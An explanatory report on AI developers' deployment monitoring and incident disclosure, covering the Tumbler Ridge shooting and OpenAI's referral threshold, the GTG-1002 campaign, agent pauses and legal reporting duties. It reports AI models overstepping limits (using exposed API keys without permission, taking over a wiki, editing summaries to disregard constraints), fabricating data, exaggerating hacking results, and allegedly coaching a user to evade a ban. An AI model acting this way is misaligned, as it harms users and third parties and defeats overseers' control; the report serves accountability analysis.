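The decision to warn someone is the hardest to reverse. In an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. The 2026 description is firmer about threats to others. It also covers alerts to the parents of some teenagers in acute distress and a planned feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, but it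 includes no step for warning the person under threat. If a user describes how he will kill his former wife, a warning may let her leave the house before the police have assessed the case, but a mistaken warning could terrify her for nothing.

Fixing the model is sometimes easy. OpenAI dealt with the flattering GPT-4o update by restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Violent conversations rarely have such a simple fix, because an answer about shotguns that is wrong for one user may be appropriate for a hunter.

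### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, in the town of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, Canada, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the town's secondary school, and then herself. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that 27 people were injured.

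OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a February 26 letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account for human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer her because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

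Van Rootselaar then used a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users missed. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (MCAC, 2026), a news story on a Maryland state website, reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, confirmed that OpenAI had contacted it after the shooting. OpenAI said it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities the year before.

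Accounts of what happened inside OpenAI in June 2025 are less well established. Mother Jones (2026) reports that staff debated whether to notify the police and that company leaders decided the case fell short of the threshold. The magazine credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting these events and says OpenAI later confirmed them. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports a further claim by the people suing OpenAI, that two of the company's reviewers judged the threat of serious violence credible and advised telling the Canadian authorities.

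The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports further claims that leaders vetoed the recommendation and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He also rejected the charge that the people making these decisions don't put safety first. In the quoted statements, he doesn't address whether reviewers recommended a referral.

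The press has also published what it says are parts of the conversations. In September 2026, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and told Van Rootselaar, on her second account, how to avoid another ban. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. According to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), a second Mother Jones report in November described the chatbot praising an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and later suggesting improvements.

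The main claims therefore rest on very different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Software flagged the account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police | OpenAI confirms it |
| OpenAI missed a second account until after the attack | OpenAI confirms it |
| Staff debated a referral | The press reported it first; Mother Jones says OpenAI confirmed it |
| Two reviewers found the threat credible and recommended a referral | Plaintiffs allege it |
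| Leaders overruled the reviewers | Plaintiffs allege it; OpenAI denies that Lehane took part |
| ChatGPT advised her on avoiding another ban | Mother Jones reports it from undisclosed sources |

The lesson of the case depends on whether the disputed claim about the two reviewers is true. If the people who read the conversations thought the threat was credible, the written criteria or the managers who applied them stopped the reviewers' warning. If no reviewer thought so, the review missed the danger, and a company would need to train its reviewers better or give them more context. OpenAI's statement that the account fell below its threshold is compatible with both versions.

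### The new threshold

By the time of the February letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. It still looks for imminent and credible risk, but it accepts less explicit evidence. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack but may still pose an imminent risk. For example, a user might write about shooting his classmates every week for two months but never mention a date. A reviewer who needed evidence of timing could not refer the case, but one using the looser criteria could. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

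She said only that the work with outside experts on the criteria took place "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because if OpenAI adopted the looser criteria before February 10, it would have reported Van Rootselaar while she was still alive had it applied them to her closed file. Whenever a company lowers its reporting threshold, it should go back to the cases that narrowly missed the old one. There shouldn't be many, and reviewers have already read them once.

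Even an early referral might not have prevented the attack. The police would have had to find her, take the report seriously and have legal grounds to intervene. But without a referral, they could not act on what OpenAI had seen.

### What Canada asked for and what it got

Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on February 24. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, writes that the minister left disappointed because the company had brought no "substantial new safety protocols". The Logic reported that the ministers told OpenAI to change its protocols quickly or the government would change them by law.

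Two days later O'Leary promised several things:

- a direct point of contact for Canadian police
- further work on the referral criteria with the government and experts, including transparency about reports to the police
- referrals to local helplines for users in distress
- better detection of banned users who return
- periodic checks on how sensitive the automatic flags should be

Solomon then also asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether to refer it to the RCMP, as *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported on March 5. A change in the threshold for referral calls for this kind of review, though it would be quicker to start with the cases that human reviewers had escalated.

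It is easier to get a promise from a company than evidence that the company has kept it. In late May, Giansante (2026) wrote in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that OpenAI had still not provided a plan for meeting its commitments on referrals and police contact. Parliament has been considering Bill C-34, which would put legal duties on chatbot companies, but it had not become law by the end of September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

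### The lawsuits and the privacy inquiry

Victims and their families filed the first seven lawsuits in April 2026. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter apologising for the failure to alert the police. In early September, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school during the attack also sued. The province's premier, David Eby, counted 30 new suits and blamed them on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

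British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI in California on September 21. The province accuses the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, and wants it to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Her party has since lost power, and in November she asked the incoming government to continue the case.

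In November OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court in California to dismiss all 41 suits. They argue that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations as it protects books and video games. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He says ChatGPT played a role similar to a psychotherapist's for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, McIntyre reports. The comparison has some force when users confide in ChatGPT as they might in a therapist, but a therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge risk and sees a few dozen people rather than hundreds of millions.

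OpenAI also tried to keep the conversations out of the public record. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely refused the request on December 3. The company had cited the Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications and privacy rules in British Columbia. Corley noted that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy. The RCMP knew of OpenAI's request and took no position, and the province opposed it. Corley allowed OpenAI to black out working instructions for weapons and one name, and set December 8 for filing the complaints publicly. The parties still have to propose what else to remove from the full logs.

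A separate inquiry has also moved slowly. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and details of its exchanges with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI didn't comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the records. In October OpenAI asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner wants to know how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers, and whether those answers could influence behaviour.

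No court has yet decided whether OpenAI was legally responsible. Ten months after the attack, most of what the public knew about the conversations came from unnamed sources and plaintiffs' court filings.

### The privacy argument against a lower threshold

After a tragedy, people want companies to report more to the police. Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues for more transparency instead. Bruno (2026) warns in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. With the 5,000 flags a day in the earlier example, such a rule would produce about 1.8 million reports a year.

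A more moderate rule also has drawbacks. Suppose reviewers examine 20,000 accounts a year for threats of violence, and five of these belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, they refer 200 accounts to the police, including two of the five. Under a looser rule, they refer 4,000, including four of the five. The looser rule gives the police a chance to stop two more attacks, but it also means reporting about 3,800 more people who would not have attacked anyone.

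The harm from reporting a user to the police depends on what the police do. A phone call to a parent is a modest intrusion, but armed officers at the door of a frightened, mentally ill man could cause a death. In a country that jails dissidents, a company that gets used to sending conversations to the police may endanger people who have threatened nobody. Some users would also stop confiding in chatbots. A man with unwanted thoughts of hurting his baby may ask a chatbot about them because he is afraid to tell a doctor, and if he expects to be reported, he may tell nobody.

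These arguments are strong against blanket reporting but much weaker against a referral when trained reviewers have read a user's history and think the danger is real. The plaintiffs say reviewers reached that conclusion in June 2025. Giansante argues for a legal duty by comparing AI companies with banks and health professionals, who can't simply set their own reporting standards. Bruno worries about over-reporting but also objects to a threshold that nobody outside the company can examine. A company could meet part of that objection by publishing its criteria, invented examples on either side of the threshold, and the number of cases it escalated, referred and turned down.

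### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In cases of organised hacking, the developer can often identify the victims from its logs and warn them directly. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code. Its report that November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers had passed the work off as legitimate security testing.

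Anthropic spent about ten days working out how far the campaign extended. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It later expanded its detection tools and improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. Deciding when to ban accounts in an investigation like this is difficult, because banning the first one immediately may alert the attackers before the company has found their other accounts, but waiting leaves the targets exposed.

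Monitoring detected the campaign while it was still running, though too late to protect the organisations the group had already entered. It also gave Anthropic a view of the attackers' methods that the victims probably didn't have. The company estimated that Claude had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions, and found that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its results, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

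Security researchers could check very little of this. Kevin Beaumont and others complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that defenders use to search their own systems for the same intruder. Without those or the names of any victims, outsiders couldn't confirm the link to China, the number of targets or Claude's share of the work. The 80–90% figure is especially hard to interpret because it depends on what counts as one piece of work. Anthropic also corrected its account of the attack's speed. It had first reported thousands of requests per second, then changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

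There are good reasons to keep victims' names private, but those reasons apply less strongly to indicators of compromise, which a company can usually publish without naming a victim. The company may still want to withhold these indicators while investigators are watching the attackers.

### Pausing and restoring an agent

An agent can cause an incident without anyone misusing it, and the developer may then have to suspend its own use of the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused internal use of a long-running model, one that works on a task for an extended period, and later restored it.

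If only a company's staff use a model, the company can reasonably pause it on fairly weak evidence. A mistaken pause sets some engineers back a few days, whereas withdrawing a public product can disrupt millions of people. The pause also needs to stop work already under way. If an agent has started twenty jobs overnight, preventing employees from launching new ones leaves those twenty running.

Deciding when to restore access is harder. Suppose an agent took an unauthorised action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. If engineers change a safeguard and then see 300 tasks without a problem, that is weak evidence that the change worked, because an unfixed agent would complete 300 tasks without a problem about 74% of the time. They would need about 3,000 such tasks to bring that chance down to 5%. The tasks also have to be long enough, because a fault that appears only after nine hours of work won't show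 up in a thousand one-hour tests.

Engineers can learn more from fewer tasks if they rerun the situations that led to the incident, with the new safeguard in place and the agent cut off from real systems. They can then restore access in stages, starting with a few employees and fewer permissions, while someone checks the agent's actions and not just its final report. Before the first stage, the company should write down what would make it pause again. Outsiders still can't tell from the company's account of the pause alone whether the fix worked or the problem just hasn't recurred.

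### Signs that a response process is failing

Repeat accounts are probably the easiest sign to measure. A developer can count how many banned users return within, say, 90 days, and how long each stays active before the developer notices. That count misses returning users the developer never recognises, so staff should also test detection by opening new accounts after a simulated ban. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI learned about the second account because the shooter's name was in the news. When a company discovers a case through the press or a police inquiry, it should search for others like it.

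Outsiders have a harder time examining decisions that were not recorded. For each serious case, the company should record what the reviewers read, which criterion they applied, what they recommended, any dissenting views, and who made the final decision and why, all before anyone knows the outcome. Such a record from June 2025 could settle much of the dispute over who recommended what at OpenAI. A company should also count how often managers overrule a recommendation to call the police. If they overrule most of them, either the reviewers are applying the wrong standard or the managers are protecting something other than the public. If they never overrule one, the managers' review may only add delay.

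A developer should use timestamps to track the time from the first flag to a human reading it, from that reading to a decision, and from the decision to the police or the victim receiving a warning. It should also look at the slowest few cases, because the average will still look fine if reviewers take two hours over most threats but nine days over one that arrived on a holiday weekend. A practice run, in which staff pass an invented threat through the whole process on a Sunday night, will show whether anyone at the company knows which police force to call.

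## What developers publish about their monitoring

OpenAI's safety page says, "We use real-world feedback to help make our AI safer and more helpful." OpenAI gives no data, rates or definitions with this claim. The claim is almost certainly true, but it would also be true of a company that used feedback badly. OpenAI used real-world feedback both when it added thumbs-up clicks to GPT-4o's training, which probably made the model more flattering, and when it withdrew that version a few days later.

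To check the claim for one fault, such as bad advice about medicines, a reader would need to know:

- which data OpenAI used (ratings, complaints, flagged chats or a random sample)
- what share of its traffic those data cover
- what it counted as bad advice, and whether it counted users, conversations or answers
- how often its grader misses bad advice or flags good advice
- what it changed as a result, and how common bad advice was before and after

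### Cards, studies, postmortems and misuse reports

System cards mostly report tests run before a model's release. OpenAI's forecasts of failures in ordinary ChatGPT traffic are closer to what readers want to know, but they are hard to compare across cards because OpenAI has changed its method.

Han and colleagues at Meta published more detail about training on clicks than OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update, including a fix that had little effect. Companies rarely publish failed fixes, although doing so could help other developers avoid repeating them. The paper describes an experiment, so it doesn't show how Meta's chatbot behaves today.

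Anthropic's postmortem on its three bugs in 2025 is easier to interpret than most because it gives the share of traffic affected. In July 2025, xAI attributed antisemitic messages posted by its chatbot Grok to a code change that it said had been live for 16 hours, but it didn't say how many people had received such messages.

Usage studies describe what people do with a model, often as averages. In October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it, according to Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*, which relays a Reuters story. An average can hide the heavy users whom a parent worried about dependence would want to know about. If 95 of 100 teenagers used ChatGPT for five minutes a day and the other five used it for three hours, the average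 would be about 14 minutes.

Misuse reports usually consist of case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a scam network that often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine. The scammers replied to the men's social media posts about golf. Google has published similar accounts of state-backed hackers using Gemini. Such details help people recognise similar scams, but the reports cover only the networks a company caught, so they can't show how many it missed.

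| Document | What companies usually include | What they usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Test scores and comparisons with an earlier model | Grader accuracy, sizes of live tests, results of earlier forecasts |
| Usage study | Common topics, averages, size of the sample | Figures for excluded traffic, heavy users hidden by averages |
| Misuse report | Attackers' methods and the company's response | Accounts examined, cases missed, bans that didn't keep the user out |
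| Postmortem | Timeline, cause and final fix | Number of people harmed, fixes that failed |
| Periodic counts | Reports or referrals in a period | Number of users and flags, false alarms, what happened afterwards |

Companies sometimes say which traffic they excluded. On its alignment blog, for example, OpenAI describes how AI judges search old chats for moments when a user's mood worsened, then look for anything ChatGPT did to cause it. The judges see only chats from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Readers therefore know the results exclude users who opted out, but not whether those users have worse experiences.

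### Exact counts that are hard to interpret

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, between January and June 2026 the company sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in the US. It also received 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs the CyberTipline, so it can confirm how many reports it received, but not how many cases OpenAI's software missed. A higher count in the next period could mean that abuse has grown, that ChatGPT has gained users, or that the software has become better at finding abuse.

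OpenAI's figure for police referrals is harder to interpret. On October 30, 2026, the company announced that it had made "over 200" referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the announcement gives no earlier figure, breakdown by country or number of arrests. It also doesn't give the number of cases that reviewers considered. OpenAI may have reported most of those cases to the police, if there were 250, or about one in a hundred, if there were 20,000.

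OpenAI said the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a farmer in Brazil who allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about planning to kill his son, aged eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

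OpenAI chose these two referrals from more than 200, so even if both prevented violence, they don't show how many of the others sent the police to someone harmless.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't said which figures the report will contain. It will be much more useful if it includes the number of cases at each stage, from flag to referral, and if the next edition uses the same definitions.

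Some disclosures describe procedures rather than results. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary response to a questionnaire for AI developers, lists the second quarter of 2025 as its reporting period. OpenAI submitted it on April 15, two weeks into that quarter, so it can explain how the company classifies risks but can hardly contain the quarter's results.

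Published information also wasn't enough to settle the dispute over whether Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI could help by publishing when the controls took effect on each test account and when the alerts went out. Tom Siegel, who directs Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, said he hopes OpenAI will share company data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Parental alerts will become a legal matter in July 2027, when California's Adam's Law takes effect.

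### Which incidents a company chooses to report

A company also decides which of its models' failures to disclose to the public. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and that OpenAI had known about it but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the takeover wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them.

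On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six incident reports. Any employee can now flag a case. Investigators then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish the case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, which may well include the most serious ones, have no deadline.

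The first reports contain useful detail about specific incidents. One model, asked for a company's earnings figures, searched for exposed API keys (passwords that programs use to reach a service) and used them without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the requested source. Another model ran code to answer a question about the sizes of lakes. When the user asked for a source, it uploaded a file to the internet to cite.

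ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI also found 27 instances of an unreleased model editing the summaries it used to continue its work so it could disregard its normal constraints. Finding 27 instances in 100 tasks would be much more alarming than finding them in ten million. OpenAI warns that the six reports aren't a full list of known cases and don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

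The framework improves on OpenAI's earlier disclosures, which the company admitted were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", but OpenAI still decides what to publish. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also disclosed similar incidents months late.

Outsiders can roughly check whether a company's reports leave much out by comparing them with incidents found independently. Suppose researchers find ten incidents without the company's help, and the company had already published four of them. Its reports then cover perhaps 40% of the incidents that outsiders can find. Researchers can infer little from this about incidents that leave no trace outside the company, and ten cases are too few for a precise estimate.

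### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores developers on what they disclose. The average score was about 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers listed the use and impact of models after release among the subjects companies were most secretive about, along with training data and computing power.

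These scores measure disclosure rather than safety, so a high score doesn't mean that a developer's monitoring works. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no point on disclosure of what it pays for licensed training data. A company earns that point by describing the payment terms, or just by saying that its contracts forbid it to share them. Similarly, a developer that admitted its self-harm classifier misses half of all cases would be more transparent than one that published nothing, even if the second developer's classifier was better. A low score does mean that readers have little information for judging the monitoring.

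### What the law requires

The main AI laws with incident-reporting duties send the reports to governments, not to the public:

| Law | What a developer must report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
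| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same kinds of incident as in California | The state, within 72 hours |

The EU defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that this definition mostly leaves out near misses. A separate rule, Article 73, covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It gives their providers 2 days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

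California's definition is much narrower. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

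If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York adopted California's definition after dropping an earlier one that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

Most failures that users notice fall outside these definitions. The flattering GPT-4o update probably wouldn't meet California's definition, and it would meet the EU's only if someone could link it to a death, serious harm to health or another listed harm. A teenager's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot almost certainly wouldn't meet California's definition. It might meet the EU's, though the developer could dispute that its chatbot led to the death.

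The public may not learn about the reported incidents either. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EU authorities have no duty to combine the reports they receive or share them with the public, and that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure of incidents. There are reasons for some secrecy, since a report on how a model evaded its controls could help someone else do the same, but that doesn't justify withholding annual totals by type of incident.

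The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements. Measure 3.5 asks them to collect and analyse information about their models after release. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither the Code nor the Act specifies a method for the analysis. One company could therefore comply by reading a random sample of chats and another by counting complaints, and their results would not be comparable.

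### Incident databases

Volunteers, researchers and international bodies have built public databases to fill part of this gap. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and includes near misses. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gathers cases from news reports.

People notice failures that monitoring software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But a database that relies on press coverage mostly records dramatic events reported in English, and a single lawsuit can produce dozens of entries.

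It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The GPT-4o update could be one entry, since it had one cause, or millions, since it affected millions of conversations. If a database has twice as many entries this year as last, chatbots may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or journalists may be paying more attention.

### From OpenAI's percentages to 4 million conversations

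Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for one kind of harm. They estimated that US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They also estimated that the chatbot encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

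No company publishes these totals, so the team built them up from other figures:

1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 18% of these users were in the US, then scaled up to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. They multiplied by 0.15%, the share of weekly users who, according to OpenAI in October 2025, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gives roughly 51,000 conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end.
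4. They multiplied by the share of answers that were bad, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

For 2024, 60% of 4 million is 2.4 million. The rate of bad answers fell sharply during 2025, so harm grew more slowly than exposure.

The third step applies one company's estimate from one month to every chatbot and every week of two years. Estimated exposure therefore tripled because the number of users did. If the share of users in distress had doubled or halved, the calculation wouldn't show it. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, may also attract a different mix of conversations from ChatGPT.

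The fourth step is even weaker because the rates of bad answers come from OpenAI's deliberately hard tests, which the company says don't represent average traffic. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in ordinary conversations, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

Most of the 2025 total depends on the 60% rate. A month-by-month version of the calculation, which assumes user numbers rose steadily, puts about four-fifths of that year's bad conversations before August.

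Other errors lower the estimate. OpenAI's 0.15% figure leaves out people who have suicidal thoughts but no plan. The calculation also counts only one conversation per user per week, although someone in a crisis may start several.

The growth from 2.4 million to 4 million is more reliable than either total. If the hard tests overstate the failure rate by the same factor in both years, harm still grew about 1.7-fold. But that factor may have changed, because OpenAI's October 2025 update improved answers about psychosis and mania less in real traffic than on hard tests. If the same was true of self-harm, the team overestimated how much chatbots improved.

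Mengesha and colleagues express medium confidence in their conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation fell. Their simulations allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the exposure figures. Of these simulations, 58.6% supported the conclusion, 31.6% were inconclusive, and the other 9.8% showed harm per conversation rising. The team chose the error allowances by rough judgement, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

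The team also searched the incident databases. For 2025, the OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries. Removing duplicates and articles about general trends left three individual cases, with four people harmed. The AI Incident Database's count for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, up from two in 2024. Much of the increase came from one entry about OpenAI's own statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so even this count partly depended on OpenAI's figures.

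The monitor's count of four people is a minimum for harm serious enough to become public. The figure of 4 million conversations is a rough estimate of bad answers, and nobody knows how many of those answers hurt someone. If a woman gets a useless reply about her suicidal thoughts and calls her sister instead, her conversation could be among the 4 million, but it would never appear in the news.

OpenAI could improve the estimate considerably by publishing the rate of bad answers in a random sample of real conversations about self-harm, along with the sample size and the grader's error rates. Google could help by publishing the share of Gemini users who have such conversations, which it hadn't done as of May 2026.

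### A checklist for reading a disclosure

1. **Find the denominator.** "27 instances" or "over 200 referrals" needs a number of tasks, users or reviewed cases beside it.
2. **Find the starting rate.** "65% fewer bad answers" means little without the old rate.
3. **Check how the company chose the conversations.** Failure rates from deliberately hard tests don't apply to ordinary use, and a random sample may contain too few rare cases to count.
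4. **List the traffic it left out.** Look for business customers, temporary chats, users who opted out and conversations with attachments.
5. **Read the definition.** "Suicidal intent" and "signs of suicidal thoughts" can give very different counts, and so can users and messages.
6. **Look for the grader's recall and precision.** Agreement between experts doesn't tell you either one.
7. **Compare the method with last time's.** If the definition or grader changed, look for results from both versions on the same sample.
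8. **Ask who picked the examples.** Two successful referrals out of 200 show that success is possible, not that it is common.
9. **Look for fixes that failed.** If every fix in a company's reports worked the first time, the company is probably leaving some out.
10. **Note who found the problem, and when.** A company that often learns of its failures from journalists has gaps in its monitoring, its reporting or both.
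11. **Go back to the previous report.** Check whether the company did what it promised and whether its forecasts came true.
12. **See whether anyone else holds the same records.** A child-protection centre can confirm how many reports it received, but usually only the developer can count the cases it never flagged.

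## What internal monitoring cannot establish on its own

Suppose a developer announces that its chatbot gave dangerous advice about medicines in 0.01% of conversations last spring, and that a change to the model has since halved the rate. To believe this, a reader has to accept that the developer looked at the relevant traffic, defined the harm sensibly, graded the conversations accurately, reported what it found and fixed the problem. The developer's own records partly support each of these five claims, but any of them can be false even if everyone involved is honest and competent.

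### "We looked at the relevant traffic"

The developer can document how it sampled conversations and how many it read or graded, but it can't learn the failure rate in conversations it never analysed.

Say it analysed 60% of its traffic, and the rate there really was 0.01%. The other 40% came from clinics with zero-retention contracts, from temporary chats and from users who had opted out. Dangerous advice was ten times as common in that traffic, at 0.1%. The overall rate is then:

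0.6 × 0.01% + 0.4 × 0.1% = 0.046%

That is 4.6 times the published figure. In a million conversations, 460 would contain dangerous advice, 400 of them in the unanalysed traffic. If the fix halves the rate in the analysed traffic and does nothing elsewhere, the published rate falls by 50%, but the total falls by less than 7%, from 460 to 430.

The excluded traffic could just as well be safer, since clinic staff may ask clearer questions than worried parents do. The published figure is within a factor of two of the truth as long as the rate in the excluded traffic is below 0.035%, but the analysed 60% doesn't show whether it is. A developer that lists its exclusions, as OpenAI did for Deployment Simulation, tells readers that there is a gap but not how much it affects the results.

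### "We defined the harm sensibly"

The developer may have a written definition of a dangerous answer that several doctors approved. Suppose it includes any answer that recommends more than the maximum dose on the label. That would cover a tenfold overdose of paracetamol, but not a normal dose of ibuprofen for someone who mentioned her kidney disease twenty messages earlier.

Suppose a developer announces how often its model gives "dangerous advice" about medication, counting only answers that exceed the maximum dose. An outside pharmacist reads 100,000 of the same conversations and finds 10 such answers, 25 that recommend a normal dose to someone for whom it is dangerous, such as a woman with kidney disease, and 15 that leave out an essential warning. The rate is 0.01%, 0.035% or 0.05%, depending on whether she counts the first group, the first two or all three. The developer may have had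 a good reason to choose the narrowest definition, since graders can apply it consistently, whereas pharmacists will argue about which warnings are essential. But a reader who sees "dangerous advice" in the announcement will probably assume that it includes normal doses that are dangerous for the person asking.

### "Our graders are accurate"

A developer may report that its grader nearly always agrees with experts. This agreement is reassuring only if the experts and the grader don't make the same mistakes. If the experts label the test messages using the developer's guide, and engineers then rewrite the grader's instructions until it matches their labels, the experts and the grader will both miss whatever the guide left out.

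For example, the guide may not cover herbal remedies. A user on the contraceptive pill asks about low mood, and the chatbot suggests St John's wort, which can make the pill less effective. The experts and the grader both follow the guide and pass the answer. They could agree on 97% of the test messages while the grader misses every case of this kind.

### "We reported what we found"

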